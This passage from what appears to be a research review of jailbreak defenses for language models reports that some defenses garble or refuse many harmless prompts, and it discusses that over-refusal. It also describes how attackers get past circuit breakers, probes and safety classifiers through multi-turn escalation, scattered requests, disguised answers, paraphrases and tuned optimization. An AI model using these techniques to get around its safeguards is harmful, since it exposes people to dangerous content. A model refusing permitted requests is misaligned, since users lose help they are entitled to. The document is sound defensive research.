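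The choice of training data had a large effect. On Llama 3, including harmful replies without their requests lowered the average success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. Separate models trained on each of six categories of harm resisted requests in their own category well, but those trained on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, generalized less well to the others than those trained on a broad one. Developers therefore need training data that covers a broad range of harmful content, but not examples of every attack.

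Zou and colleagues also tried detecting harmful states instead of changing them. They trained probes on the same data and stopped the reply as soon as a probe flagged a token. On Mistral, the better of two probes had about the same false-alarm rate as rerouting but stopped fewer attacks. GCG succeeded 14.6% of the time against the probe and 11.2% against rerouting, while TAP-Transfer succeeded 26.2% and 17.5% of the time. The attacks were not designed to evade the probe, so an attacker who knew about it might succeed more often.

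### Garbled answers to harmless prompts

Circuit breakers seemed to do little damage to ordinary use. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3, and average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most half a point. On the 500 WildChat requests, refusals, which included incoherent replies, rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3.

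Circuit breakers did much more damage to replies to harmless prompts that look harmful. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, Wertheizer and colleagues found that the defense garbled 77% of Llama 3's replies and 22% of Mistral's. Llama 3's measured refusal rate fell by 49 points because nonsense doesn't count as a refusal, so a developer who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the defense made the model more helpful.

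In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the released models on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, another collection of requests that resemble harmful ones. The share answered fell from 92% to 52% on Llama 3 and from 100% to 82% on Mistral. The share hardly changed on XSTest, but as Hu and colleagues point out, circuit-breaker training includes XSTest's prompts, so a good score there is weak evidence of how the models handle new prompts. Some of the resistance to fluent attacks may therefore come from disrupting sensitive conversations whether or not they are harmful.

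### Attacks on the embeddings

Zou and colleagues also tested an attacker who can feed the model arbitrary embedding vectors instead of text. This attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the defended Mistral model and 9.6% of those to the defended Llama 3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised both figures to 100% with three changes. They replaced the optimizer, started the search from a readable instruction instead of a row of x's, and sampled a reply after every five steps, for 20 replies per request. The first two changes alone raised the success rates to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3.

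The automatic judge probably didn't inflate these results. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies that it had labeled harmful and found one mistake, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Among 20 replies labeled harmless, they found three that were harmful.

A user who can only type text can't submit such vectors. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models and consider it mainly relevant to models whose weights anyone can download. It also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore doesn't predict how often a suffix or a persuasive prompt would succeed. But it contradicts the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful output. It left open whether ordinary text could get the defended models to produce that output.

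### Best-of-N and natural prompts

Hu and colleagues included the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 in their evaluation of distributional adversarial training. These are its success rates on 100 requests:

| Attack | No defense | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39% | 3% |
| PAIR | 30% | 9% |
| Plain request, sampled repeatedly | 33% | 13% |
| Best-of-N, with random changes to the text | 99% | 56% |
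| Natural prompts from a diffusion model | 98% | 92% |
| At least one attack | 100% | 94% |

The results for GCG and PAIR agree well with the original ones, and the six-point gap between them after the defense could be due to chance. Best-of-N and natural prompts did far better, partly because they had about a thousand tries per request. If every try had the same, independent chance of success, circuit breakers would have cut the success rate per try from about 0.46% to 0.08% for best-of-N, but only from about 0.38% to 0.25% for natural prompts. These estimates are rough because requests differ in difficulty, but they suggest that the number of tries isn't the only reason natural prompts succeeded.

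Natural prompts had also defeated CAT. They need not contain any persuasion, so their 92% success rate here isn't an estimate for PAP.

### Whether fluent prompts keep internal states harmless

Fluent prompts might get past circuit breakers because they lead the model to harmful content through internal states that resemble harmless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this idea with Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and uses the model's answers to move gradually toward a harmful request. They automated the attack and made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama 3 and 54.2% against the circuit-breaker version. The difference is about as large as the margin of error, so the defense may have had little effect.

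The team then studied five successful conversations, which they had written by hand. They kept the final harmful reply the same, changed the text before it, and recorded the model's states as it read the reply. They labeled each token's state as harmful or harmless using a probe trained on the circuit-breaker and retain sets. The probe was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples from those sets.

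The probe labeled most of the reply's tokens harmless when they followed the full conversation, but it labeled many more of them harmful when they followed a plain harmful request instead. The share labeled harmful also tended to fall as the team restored more of the conversation, usually dropping sharply when they added the second-to-last exchange. The model's states therefore depended on the preceding text as well as the reply itself, contrary to the assumption behind circuit breakers.

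The probe's results were nearly identical when the team put the whole exchange into a single user message instead of splitting it into turns. Hiding the model's earlier answers increased the share of harmful labels in some conversations but had much less effect in others. The harmless context seems to matter most, which suggests that a long single prompt could have the same effect as a multi-turn conversation.

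The evidence comes from only five conversations and one attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have responded to some other difference between its training examples and Crescendo. A control could place an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the harmful reply. If the probe still labeled the reply harmless, the cause could be length or format rather than Crescendo's gradual approach. The study did not measure the model's internal states under GCG or persuasive prompts.

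Chua and colleagues' results for PAIR suggest the opposite, because the harmfulness signal returned once the model began to answer. A defense that acts on the reply should therefore catch PAIR, and circuit breakers do stop most PAIR attacks. Both studies may be right, since Chua and colleagues examined prompts that had beaten an undefended model, while Bullwinkel and colleagues examined conversations that had also beaten circuit breakers. Those conversations may have been the ones that kept the model's states looking harmless.

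*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that gaps in the training data are partly responsible. When harmful multi-turn conversations were added to the circuit breakers' training data, Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 34% to 10%, and that of ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, fell from 58.5% to 16.5%. Many of the harmful states in these conversations were therefore different enough from harmless ones for training to separate them.

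The extra training made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 7% to 24% on XSTest and from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench. Lu and colleagues plotted the model's states and found that those for some harmless questions on sensitive subjects were mixed with those for harmful prompts. Disrupting the harmful states therefore disrupted some harmless ones too.

Their own method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that separates the two groups. Let *x*<sub>ref</sub> be a refusal of a harmful request and *x*<sub>b</sub> a harmless but sensitive question with a helpful answer:

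$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'(x_{\text{ref}}),\,h(x_b))\big)$$

The loss uses refusals because training moves most harmful states toward refusal states anyway. With this term, Crescendo stayed at 10% and ActorAttack at 16.5%, but refusals on OR-Bench returned to 8%. On PHTest, another set of harmless prompts, refusals fell from 52% to 29%, still about twice the original rate. The main comparison covered only multi-turn attacks, so it gives no evidence about suffix attacks.

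### Later methods tested on suffixes and persuasion

Yousefpour and colleagues tested GCG and PAP on the same models. Their method, RepBend, is a fine-tuning method like circuit breakers but measures distance differently. Let *v*<sub>safe</sub> be the change in the model's states on safe text and *v*<sub>unsafe</sub> the change on unsafe text. The loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_{\text{safe}}\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2 - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

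The first two terms keep safe states in place and push unsafe ones away. In the third, *A* is the set of new states on unsafe prompts, and the term rewards high average similarity among them, which encourages a consistent refusal instead of random text. The last term keeps answers to safe prompts close to the original model's. These are the results on Mistral-7B:

| Defense | Plain request | GCG | PAP | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
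|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 19.4% | 97% |
| Circuit breakers, released model | 13.4% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 82% |
| Circuit breakers, retrained by the RepBend team | 16.3% | 25.0% | 13.1% | 98% |
| RepBend | 1.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 94% |

GCG and PAP were equally successful against the released circuit-breaker model, and GCG was more successful against the retrained one. Circuit breakers therefore do not always make a model more robust to gibberish than to persuasion. Persuasion succeeded less often than the plain request against both versions.

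PAP was a fairly weak attack in this test. It succeeded on 19% of requests to R2D2, compared with 65% in *MIXAT*, where it had ten tries per request. RepBend's training data also included jailbreak prompts, so PAP's low success rate against it doesn't show that a defense trained only on plain harmful text would do as well. On OR-Bench, Wertheizer and colleagues found that RepBend raised refusals by about nine percentage points on Llama 3 and ten on Mistral. They also found that it garbled 10% of Mistral's replies.

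Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, identify a gap in the original rerouting loss. It moves harmful states away from their old positions, but nothing keeps the new positions away from harmless states. Their method adds this separation and also pulls harmful states together. With *h*′ as the new state on a harmful text, *h* the old one, *h̄*′ the average of the new harmful states, *d* a distance and *m* a margin, the harmful part of the loss is

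$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h',\bar h') - d(h',h) + m\big)$$

This loss reaches zero once the new state is at least *m* closer to the harmful average than to its old position. A matching term keeps harmless states near their old positions and away from the harmful average. During training, an added module also searches for harmful states that are hard to distinguish from harmless ones, the kind that Crescendo seems to produce.

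Compared with earlier defenses of this type, the method lowered the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 from 29% to 5%, and that of REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger relative of GCG, from 14% to 0%. Both are optimized attacks, so these results don't show how well the method handles persuasion. Simko and colleagues also note that the replies REINFORCE-GCG gets from circuit-breaker models often begin to stutter and become mostly unusable, although the judge still counts them as harmful. In Wertheizer's tests, the new method garbled 28% of replies on Llama 3 and 34% on Mistral.

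AnchorRep, Wertheizer's own defense, which changes how a model arranges harmful prompts internally, garbled none. The team attacked five defended models directly, with these changes in success rate, in percentage points:

| Attack | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna | Qwen 1.5 | Phi-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | −36 | −32 | −32 | −12 | −22 |
| AutoDAN | −4 | −74 | −38 | 0 | −12 | −26 |
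| PAIR | −50 | −10 | −14 | −2 | −10 | −17 |
| TAP | −8 | 0 | −14 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

PAIR's average depends heavily on Llama 3; on the other four models, its success rate fell by an average of nine points. TAP's success rate changed very little on most models. A change of zero can also mean that the attack rarely worked even without the defense, so the averages are only a rough guide. Some defended models gave fluent answers about invented devices or products with no usable instructions, which the team calls "hollow compliance". An automatic judge can mistake these answers for successful attacks, so the team checked apparent jailbreaks by hand.

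Chua and colleagues designed HARC to make recognizing harm lead to refusal. Let *p*<sub>harm</sub> and *p*<sub>ref</sub> be the cosines between the model's states and the directions for harmfulness and refusal. On a harmful prompt, training minimizes

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

This loss is zero only when both signals reach the margin *m*. On harmless prompts, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the model doesn't recognize the harm until it starts writing. The average success rate over four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 and 4.8 on Qwen 2.5, without an increase in over-refusal. After training, role-play and PAIR prompts produced states like those of plain harmful requests. The evaluation covered attacks that need only black-box access, so it didn't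 test robustness to GCG run directly against the model.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examines JBShield, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal states. Standard GCG had a reported success rate of 0% against JBShield, but a version that also optimized against the detector reached 53.4%. The paper proposes a replacement that checks the refusal direction at several layers and token positions and flags unusual patterns. The replacement perfectly detected five of nine standard attack types, and an attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded only 7% of the time, using 13 times as much computation. But the paper lists attacks in natural-sounding language as an unsolved problem.

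## Classifiers and reasoning that judge what is being asked

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal states, which can look harmless even while the model writes something harmful. A classifier, often a second language model, instead reads the prompt, the reply or both, and blocks text about forbidden subjects. Some newer models make a similar judgment themselves by reasoning about a safety policy before they answer. A request's subject doesn't depend on whether the prompt is gibberish or fluent, so these defenses might work against both optimized suffixes and persuasion.

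### Known wording and harmful subjects

Classifiers detect different things depending on their training examples. Meta's Prompt-Guard, a small model trained on known jailbreaks, recognizes their wording. Meta's Llama Guard, trained on harmful and harmless content, recognizes subject matter. In principle, Prompt-Guard should flag a role-play template even if the question inside it is harmless, and Llama Guard should flag a harmful question however politely a user phrases it.

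*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on the same attacks, first separately and then together, using 160 forbidden questions and nine models. The defenses were Prompt-Guard, three versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool, a perplexity filter, erase-and-check and a self-reminder. The table gives average success rates for seven of the attacks. GCG and AutoDAN were run only on the five open models.

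| Attack | No defense | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a handwritten role-play template | 62% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 70% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| LAA, a template plus a suffix found by random search | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| DrAttack, which uses harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 41% | 36% |

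Prompt-Guard stopped the attacks that start from a handwritten template, because the variations still resemble the original. It also cut GCG's success rate by 79%, although GCG uses no template, apparently because gibberish looks enough like a known attack. But it cut the success rates of the fluent attacks PAIR and TAP by only 12% and 9%. Llama Guard 3 let more of the template attacks through but worked better against fluent prompts, cutting PAIR's success rate by 48% and TAP's by 42%. It cut GCG's by 70%.

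A classifier trained on subject matter can still perform poorly. OpenAI's moderation tool, which also looks for harmful content, had almost no effect on any attack. The original Llama Guard cut GCG's success rate by 33% and PAIR's by 28%, so the later version improved against both.

With all eight defenses in place, PAIR and TAP still succeeded on more than 15% of questions, while the template attacks almost never did. Chu and colleagues conclude that diverse, natural prompts are harder to detect. But the choice of questions may explain part of the gap. The models answered 42% of the questions without a jailbreak, because the set includes subjects such as political campaigning and impersonation that many models treat as harmless. Prompt-Guard can block a template regardless of the question, but a content classifier is unlikely to block a question it classifies as acceptable.

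Combining defenses also increases false alarms. Seven of the eight defenses can block a prompt or reply. If each wrongly blocked 2% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, together they would block about 13%.

A general-purpose model can look for jailbreak techniques without special training. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which students had jailbroken a small model. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts. When its instructions included a list of techniques in seven families, one of which was persuasion, it recognized 78.0%. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that labels based on harm provide little information about conversations like these, because the intent emerges only gradually. All 91 conversations were successful jailbreaks, so the test can't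 show how often GPT-5 would mistake a harmless conversation for a jailbreak attempt.

### Checking the answer

An output classifier reads only the model's reply, so neither an adversarial suffix nor a persuasive argument in the prompt can influence it directly. Like circuit breakers, it could in theory stop both kinds of attack, because both aim to produce the same harmful answers.

Anthropic built a system on this idea, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It pairs an output classifier with an input classifier, which reads the prompt. Training works as follows:

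1. Developers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry.
2. A model without safety training writes requests on these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models translate and paraphrase the examples, and the developers add known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
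4. Developers fine-tune both classifiers on the results, with ordinary harmless text added to limit false alarms.

The input classifier learns to recognize both harmful subject matter and jailbreak wording. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped 1.17% of them only after the user would have seen harmful information.

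Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

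An improved version used smaller classifiers, more examples of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the main results:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of jailbreaks unlike those in training | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals in 5,000 real conversations | – | 0.38 points higher |
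| Computing cost of running the system | – | 23.7% higher |

Refusals increased more for harmless questions about chemistry. The people who attacked the prototype did not attack this version. The low success rate of attacks on it was measured with prepared prompts, although some were designed to get past classifiers.

Output classifiers did better on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak than on familiar ones, which supports the case for checking answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A prompt unlike those the input classifier was trained on can still lead to an answer like those the output classifier was trained on. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse, and poor answers may look more suspicious. Only the first reason would apply to a persuasive prompt that doesn't make the answer worse.

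The paper lists GCG among the attacks that an output classifier mitigates, but it doesn't report separate success rates for suffix attacks and persuasion attacks. That the classifier stops both is therefore inferred from how it works and from its results on a mixture of attacks.

### Scattered requests and disguised answers

An output classifier can miss a harmful answer if it is disguised. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier classifier design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and the model puts them together. The input classifier sees only the pieces. In an obfuscation attack, the model replaces sensitive terms with harmless ones or answers in metaphors. The output classifier can't decode the reply because the key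 is in the prompt, which it doesn't see.

Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

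Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and can therefore interpret a code that the prompt defines. Unlike an output classifier, though, it is exposed to the attacker's own text, so a suffix or an argument could in principle influence its judgment.

Exchange classifiers take more compute to run because a larger model has to check the reply. The team reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so a false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check.

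The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe calculates a score from the activations that the guarded model has already produced, which costs almost nothing. It has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to an entire exchange. A harmful exchange usually begins with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that text as suspicious. The team therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens and gives each position *t* a weight in the training loss:

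$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, which is higher for text that looks more harmful, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, two positions with scores of −4 and 2 get weights of 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a high score at any position gets a large weight and a large penalty, which discourages false alarms.

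In Anthropic's tests, the probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averaged the two scores with nearly equal weight. Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, apparently because probes and classifiers make different mistakes.

The team had people attack four versions of the system. The team counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

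| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals of real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the last system, no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions. The system also had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, about 5 per million queries, compared with 19 for the older design. But these rates are based on very few jailbreaks. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every query were an independent try, the newer one would still have had about a 15% chance of doing at least this well. The comparison is also uneven, because the systems guarded different Claude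 models and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through. The evidence that the newer system is cheaper to run is much clearer than the evidence that it is more robust.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that drop can't be due to the new architecture, because their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

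These tests count strategies that work on many questions, while most research on suffixes and persuasion measures success on single requests. A persuasive prompt that obtained one dangerous answer would raise an attack success rate but would not count as a high-risk jailbreak here. The classifiers also cover only a few weapons subjects, where a low rate of false alarms is easier to achieve than across every kind of harmful request.

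### Requests with an innocent purpose

Some requests are hard to judge even when nothing is hidden. Some of the most successful reports against Anthropic's 2025 prototype used harmless paraphrases, in which the attacker replaced the name of a dangerous substance with a general term and asked about the technique, as a chemistry student might. Other reports obtained very long answers, which could score highly for the amount of detail without being very useful.

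Changing the question in this way can also keep the attacker from getting the answer they wanted. Sharma and colleagues gave a random sample of the red-teaming prompts to a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training lowered this to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably low because attackers had changed the original questions so much to avoid detection.

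Persuasive prompts can exploit the same ambiguity by giving a respectable reason for the request. A classifier has more evidence of harm when a request has no plausible innocent purpose. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that a pipeline of input and output classifiers stopped PAP entirely on a set of unmistakably harmful requests, but did not stop an attack built for that pipeline.

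### Reasoning about a safety policy

A model that reasons before answering can work out what a prompt is really asking for and compare it with a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They insert the relevant part of the safety policy into its instructions and have it reason about requests and answer them.
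3. A second model, which also has the policy, filters the results.
4. Developers remove the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it without having it in the prompt.
5. In reinforcement learning, the second model rewards answers that follow the policy.

In the published example, a user encodes a request and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded text. The model decodes it in its reasoning, recognizes the trick and refuses. The model might likewise identify a harmful request wrapped in a persuasive argument and refuse it. OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless prompts. The results don't separate gibberish attacks from persuasive ones.

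*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. One attack optimizes embedding vectors directly, as did the attack that defeated circuit breakers. Another is a program similar to PAIR, which writes up to 25 fluent prompts and learns from each failure.

Longer reasoning generally weakened both attacks when the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. But it gave little protection against the fluent attack when the request was for harmful information, and that attack usually succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Fluency alone can't explain the difference, because longer reasoning made the same program less successful on arithmetic.

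Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguity. Early on, the program usually removed the harmful purpose from the request. It turned one request for help hiding self-harm plans into a general question about online privacy. OpenAI's policy may fully allow an answer to that question, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as a successful attack. More reasoning can't fix a disagreement between the policy and the judge. The team didn't run the embedding attack on harmful requests, so the study doesn't directly compare optimized and fluent attacks on them.

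Longer reasoning did help against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks. Human attackers also needed more attempts per success, averaging 11 at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed.

OpenAI has since changed how it trains models to handle ambiguous requests. It trained the earlier o3 to refuse certain prompts, but for GPT-5 Thinking it used the method proposed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which judges the safety of the answer instead. A model trained this way could give general information without the dangerous details, so it wouldn't have to decide whether the user's stated reason was true.

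*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compares GCG and PAIR directly. Models fine-tuned on examples of reasoning resisted GCG better than models trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but they resisted PAIR less well. The paper suggests that a reasoning model can still give a safe final answer after a suffix has disrupted its reasoning, while a model without reasoning produces only one response for the suffix to corrupt. The groups differed in both training method and use of reasoning, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

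*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that longer reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and proposes that it helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning should help less against gibberish than against ordinary prose, unless developers have also trained the model on attacks.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, can also become more robust with longer reasoning. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

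## Human and adaptive attackers

Developers usually test a defense with automated attacks that other researchers designed before the defense existed. Real attackers can study the defense, change their approach after a refusal and keep trying. Some researchers have hired people to attack defended models, and others have tuned automated attacks to each defense, to find out whether attack success rates stay low against attackers who adapt.

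### People against four defenses

In 2024 the data company Scale AI had experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, try to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The defenses were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), Cygnet, and DERTA, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* describes the procedure for each of 240 HarmBench behaviors:

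1. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to obtain the behavior through a chat window, with no limit on the number of turns.
2. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started again without seeing it.
3. A reviewer checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and another reviewer checked that result.
4. GPT-4o made a final check, which discarded 6–12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved.

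The team also ran six automated attacks on every defense except Cygnet, whose figures come from its developers' paper. These are the results for three of the automated attacks, for all of them combined, and for people:

| Attack | Circuit breakers | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (the genetic version) | 0.4% | 0% | 29.6% | 0% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% |
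| At least one automated attack | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Human red-teamers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |

Human attackers had success rates 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined automated attacks on the three defenses that Scale AI tested against both. For Cygnet, the human and automated success rates come from separate experiments, possibly with different system prompts, so the exact gap is uncertain. But people obtained 169 of 240 behaviors from Cygnet, while the reported success rate for automated attacks was zero.

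The automated scores also made Cygnet look safer than ordinary circuit breakers, but human red-teamers broke it more often. Different red-teamers may have attacked each defense, which could explain part of the difference.

GCG and PAIR had similar success rates on each defense, and any difference between them could be due to chance. Circuit breakers stopped nearly all gibberish suffixes and nearly all of PAIR's fluent prompts, but people still succeeded on half of the behaviors. A developer who tested the defense only with GCG and PAIR might have wrongly concluded that it worked against both gibberish and fluent attacks.

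### What gave people the advantage

Readable prose can't be the main reason the human jailbreaks worked, because PAIR's prompts are readable too and rarely worked on circuit breakers or LAT. Some of the human jailbreaks weren't fluent. One tactic that worked on all four defenses was to hide the request among symbols, synonyms or unrelated text. The study never varied fluency while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show how much fluency contributed.

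Conversation is a more likely reason. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, while all six automated attacks used a single message. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' small test, the automated multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 about as often as people did here. This suggests that a program can do much of what the human attackers did if it has several turns.

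However, these attacks may not need to be delivered over several turns. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) rewrote Scale AI's 537 successful conversations as single messages in three fixed formats and sent them to four models. The success rate rose in six of the twelve comparisons with the original conversations and fell in the other six, for an average gain of about two points. The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 points counts the best of the three formats for each conversation, which gives the attacker three tries. The four models lacked the defenses that Scale AI had tested, so the single messages might succeed less often against those defenses.

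The turns may have mainly helped the red-teamers write the attack. They learned from each reply which wording the model accepted, and the flattened message kept the wording they arrived at. An attacker who never saw those replies might not have found it.

*MultiBreak* (2026) gives evidence that adding turns itself makes attacks more successful. Success rose with the number of turns, by up to 44.8% for six-turn conversations in some categories of harm. But the largest gains came from the five categories where single-turn attacks had done worst. Choosing categories this way exaggerates the gain, because some of those single-turn scores will have been low by chance. In addition, a separate program wrote the single-turn prompts, so the attacks differed in more than the number of turns.

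Extra attempts could also explain part of the human advantage. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors, first with a limit of 50 exchanges with the model and then with a limit of 10. The lower limit cut the success rate of one attack, ActorBreaker, by 20 to 36 points, depending on the model, but changed Crescendo's by five points at most. The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. One that escalates from small requests succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4o according to its own judge, but 18% of the time when three judges had to agree.

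With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of behaviors on GPT-4o and 18% on GPT-5, so multi-turn attacks don't depend entirely on large budgets or lenient judges. Scale AI's red-teamers could send unlimited messages within their 30 minutes, and up to three of them could work on one behavior. The study doesn't report how a smaller budget would have affected their success rate.

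Skill remains a possible cause, and the red-teamers' comments suggest that part of it was adapting to each defense. One reported that a trick that worked well against Cygnet almost never worked on LAT, and described finding another that did. Several learned to avoid particular words that made the model with circuit breakers produce gibberish. One complained that the same sensitivity ruined answers to ordinary medical questions.

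Skill at jailbreaking was less useful when the attacker also needed expert knowledge. Scale AI ran a second test on a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical training in biology. Even with 240 hours in total and no time limit per question, they succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defenses, but more often than the automated attacks.

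### Attacks tuned to the defense

An automated attack can also adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses using gradient-based optimization, reinforcement learning, search, and human red-teaming. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the model.

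Only two of the 12 defenses, circuit breakers and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), were built against jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests. RPO adds a defensive instruction that developers have optimized against known attacks. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests using ordinary prose, and a gradient-based token search based on GCG succeeded on 96%.

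The most successful optimized attacks also produced readable text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the wording directly. A defense that stops only gibberish therefore blocks the method a determined attacker needs least.

The attack on circuit breakers had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. Its scoring used the probabilities that the defended model assigned to harmful text, which a chat window doesn't show, and the attacking model had a description of the defense. Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had left open whether ordinary text can get past circuit breakers. This attack shows that it can, but not how often a casual attacker would succeed.

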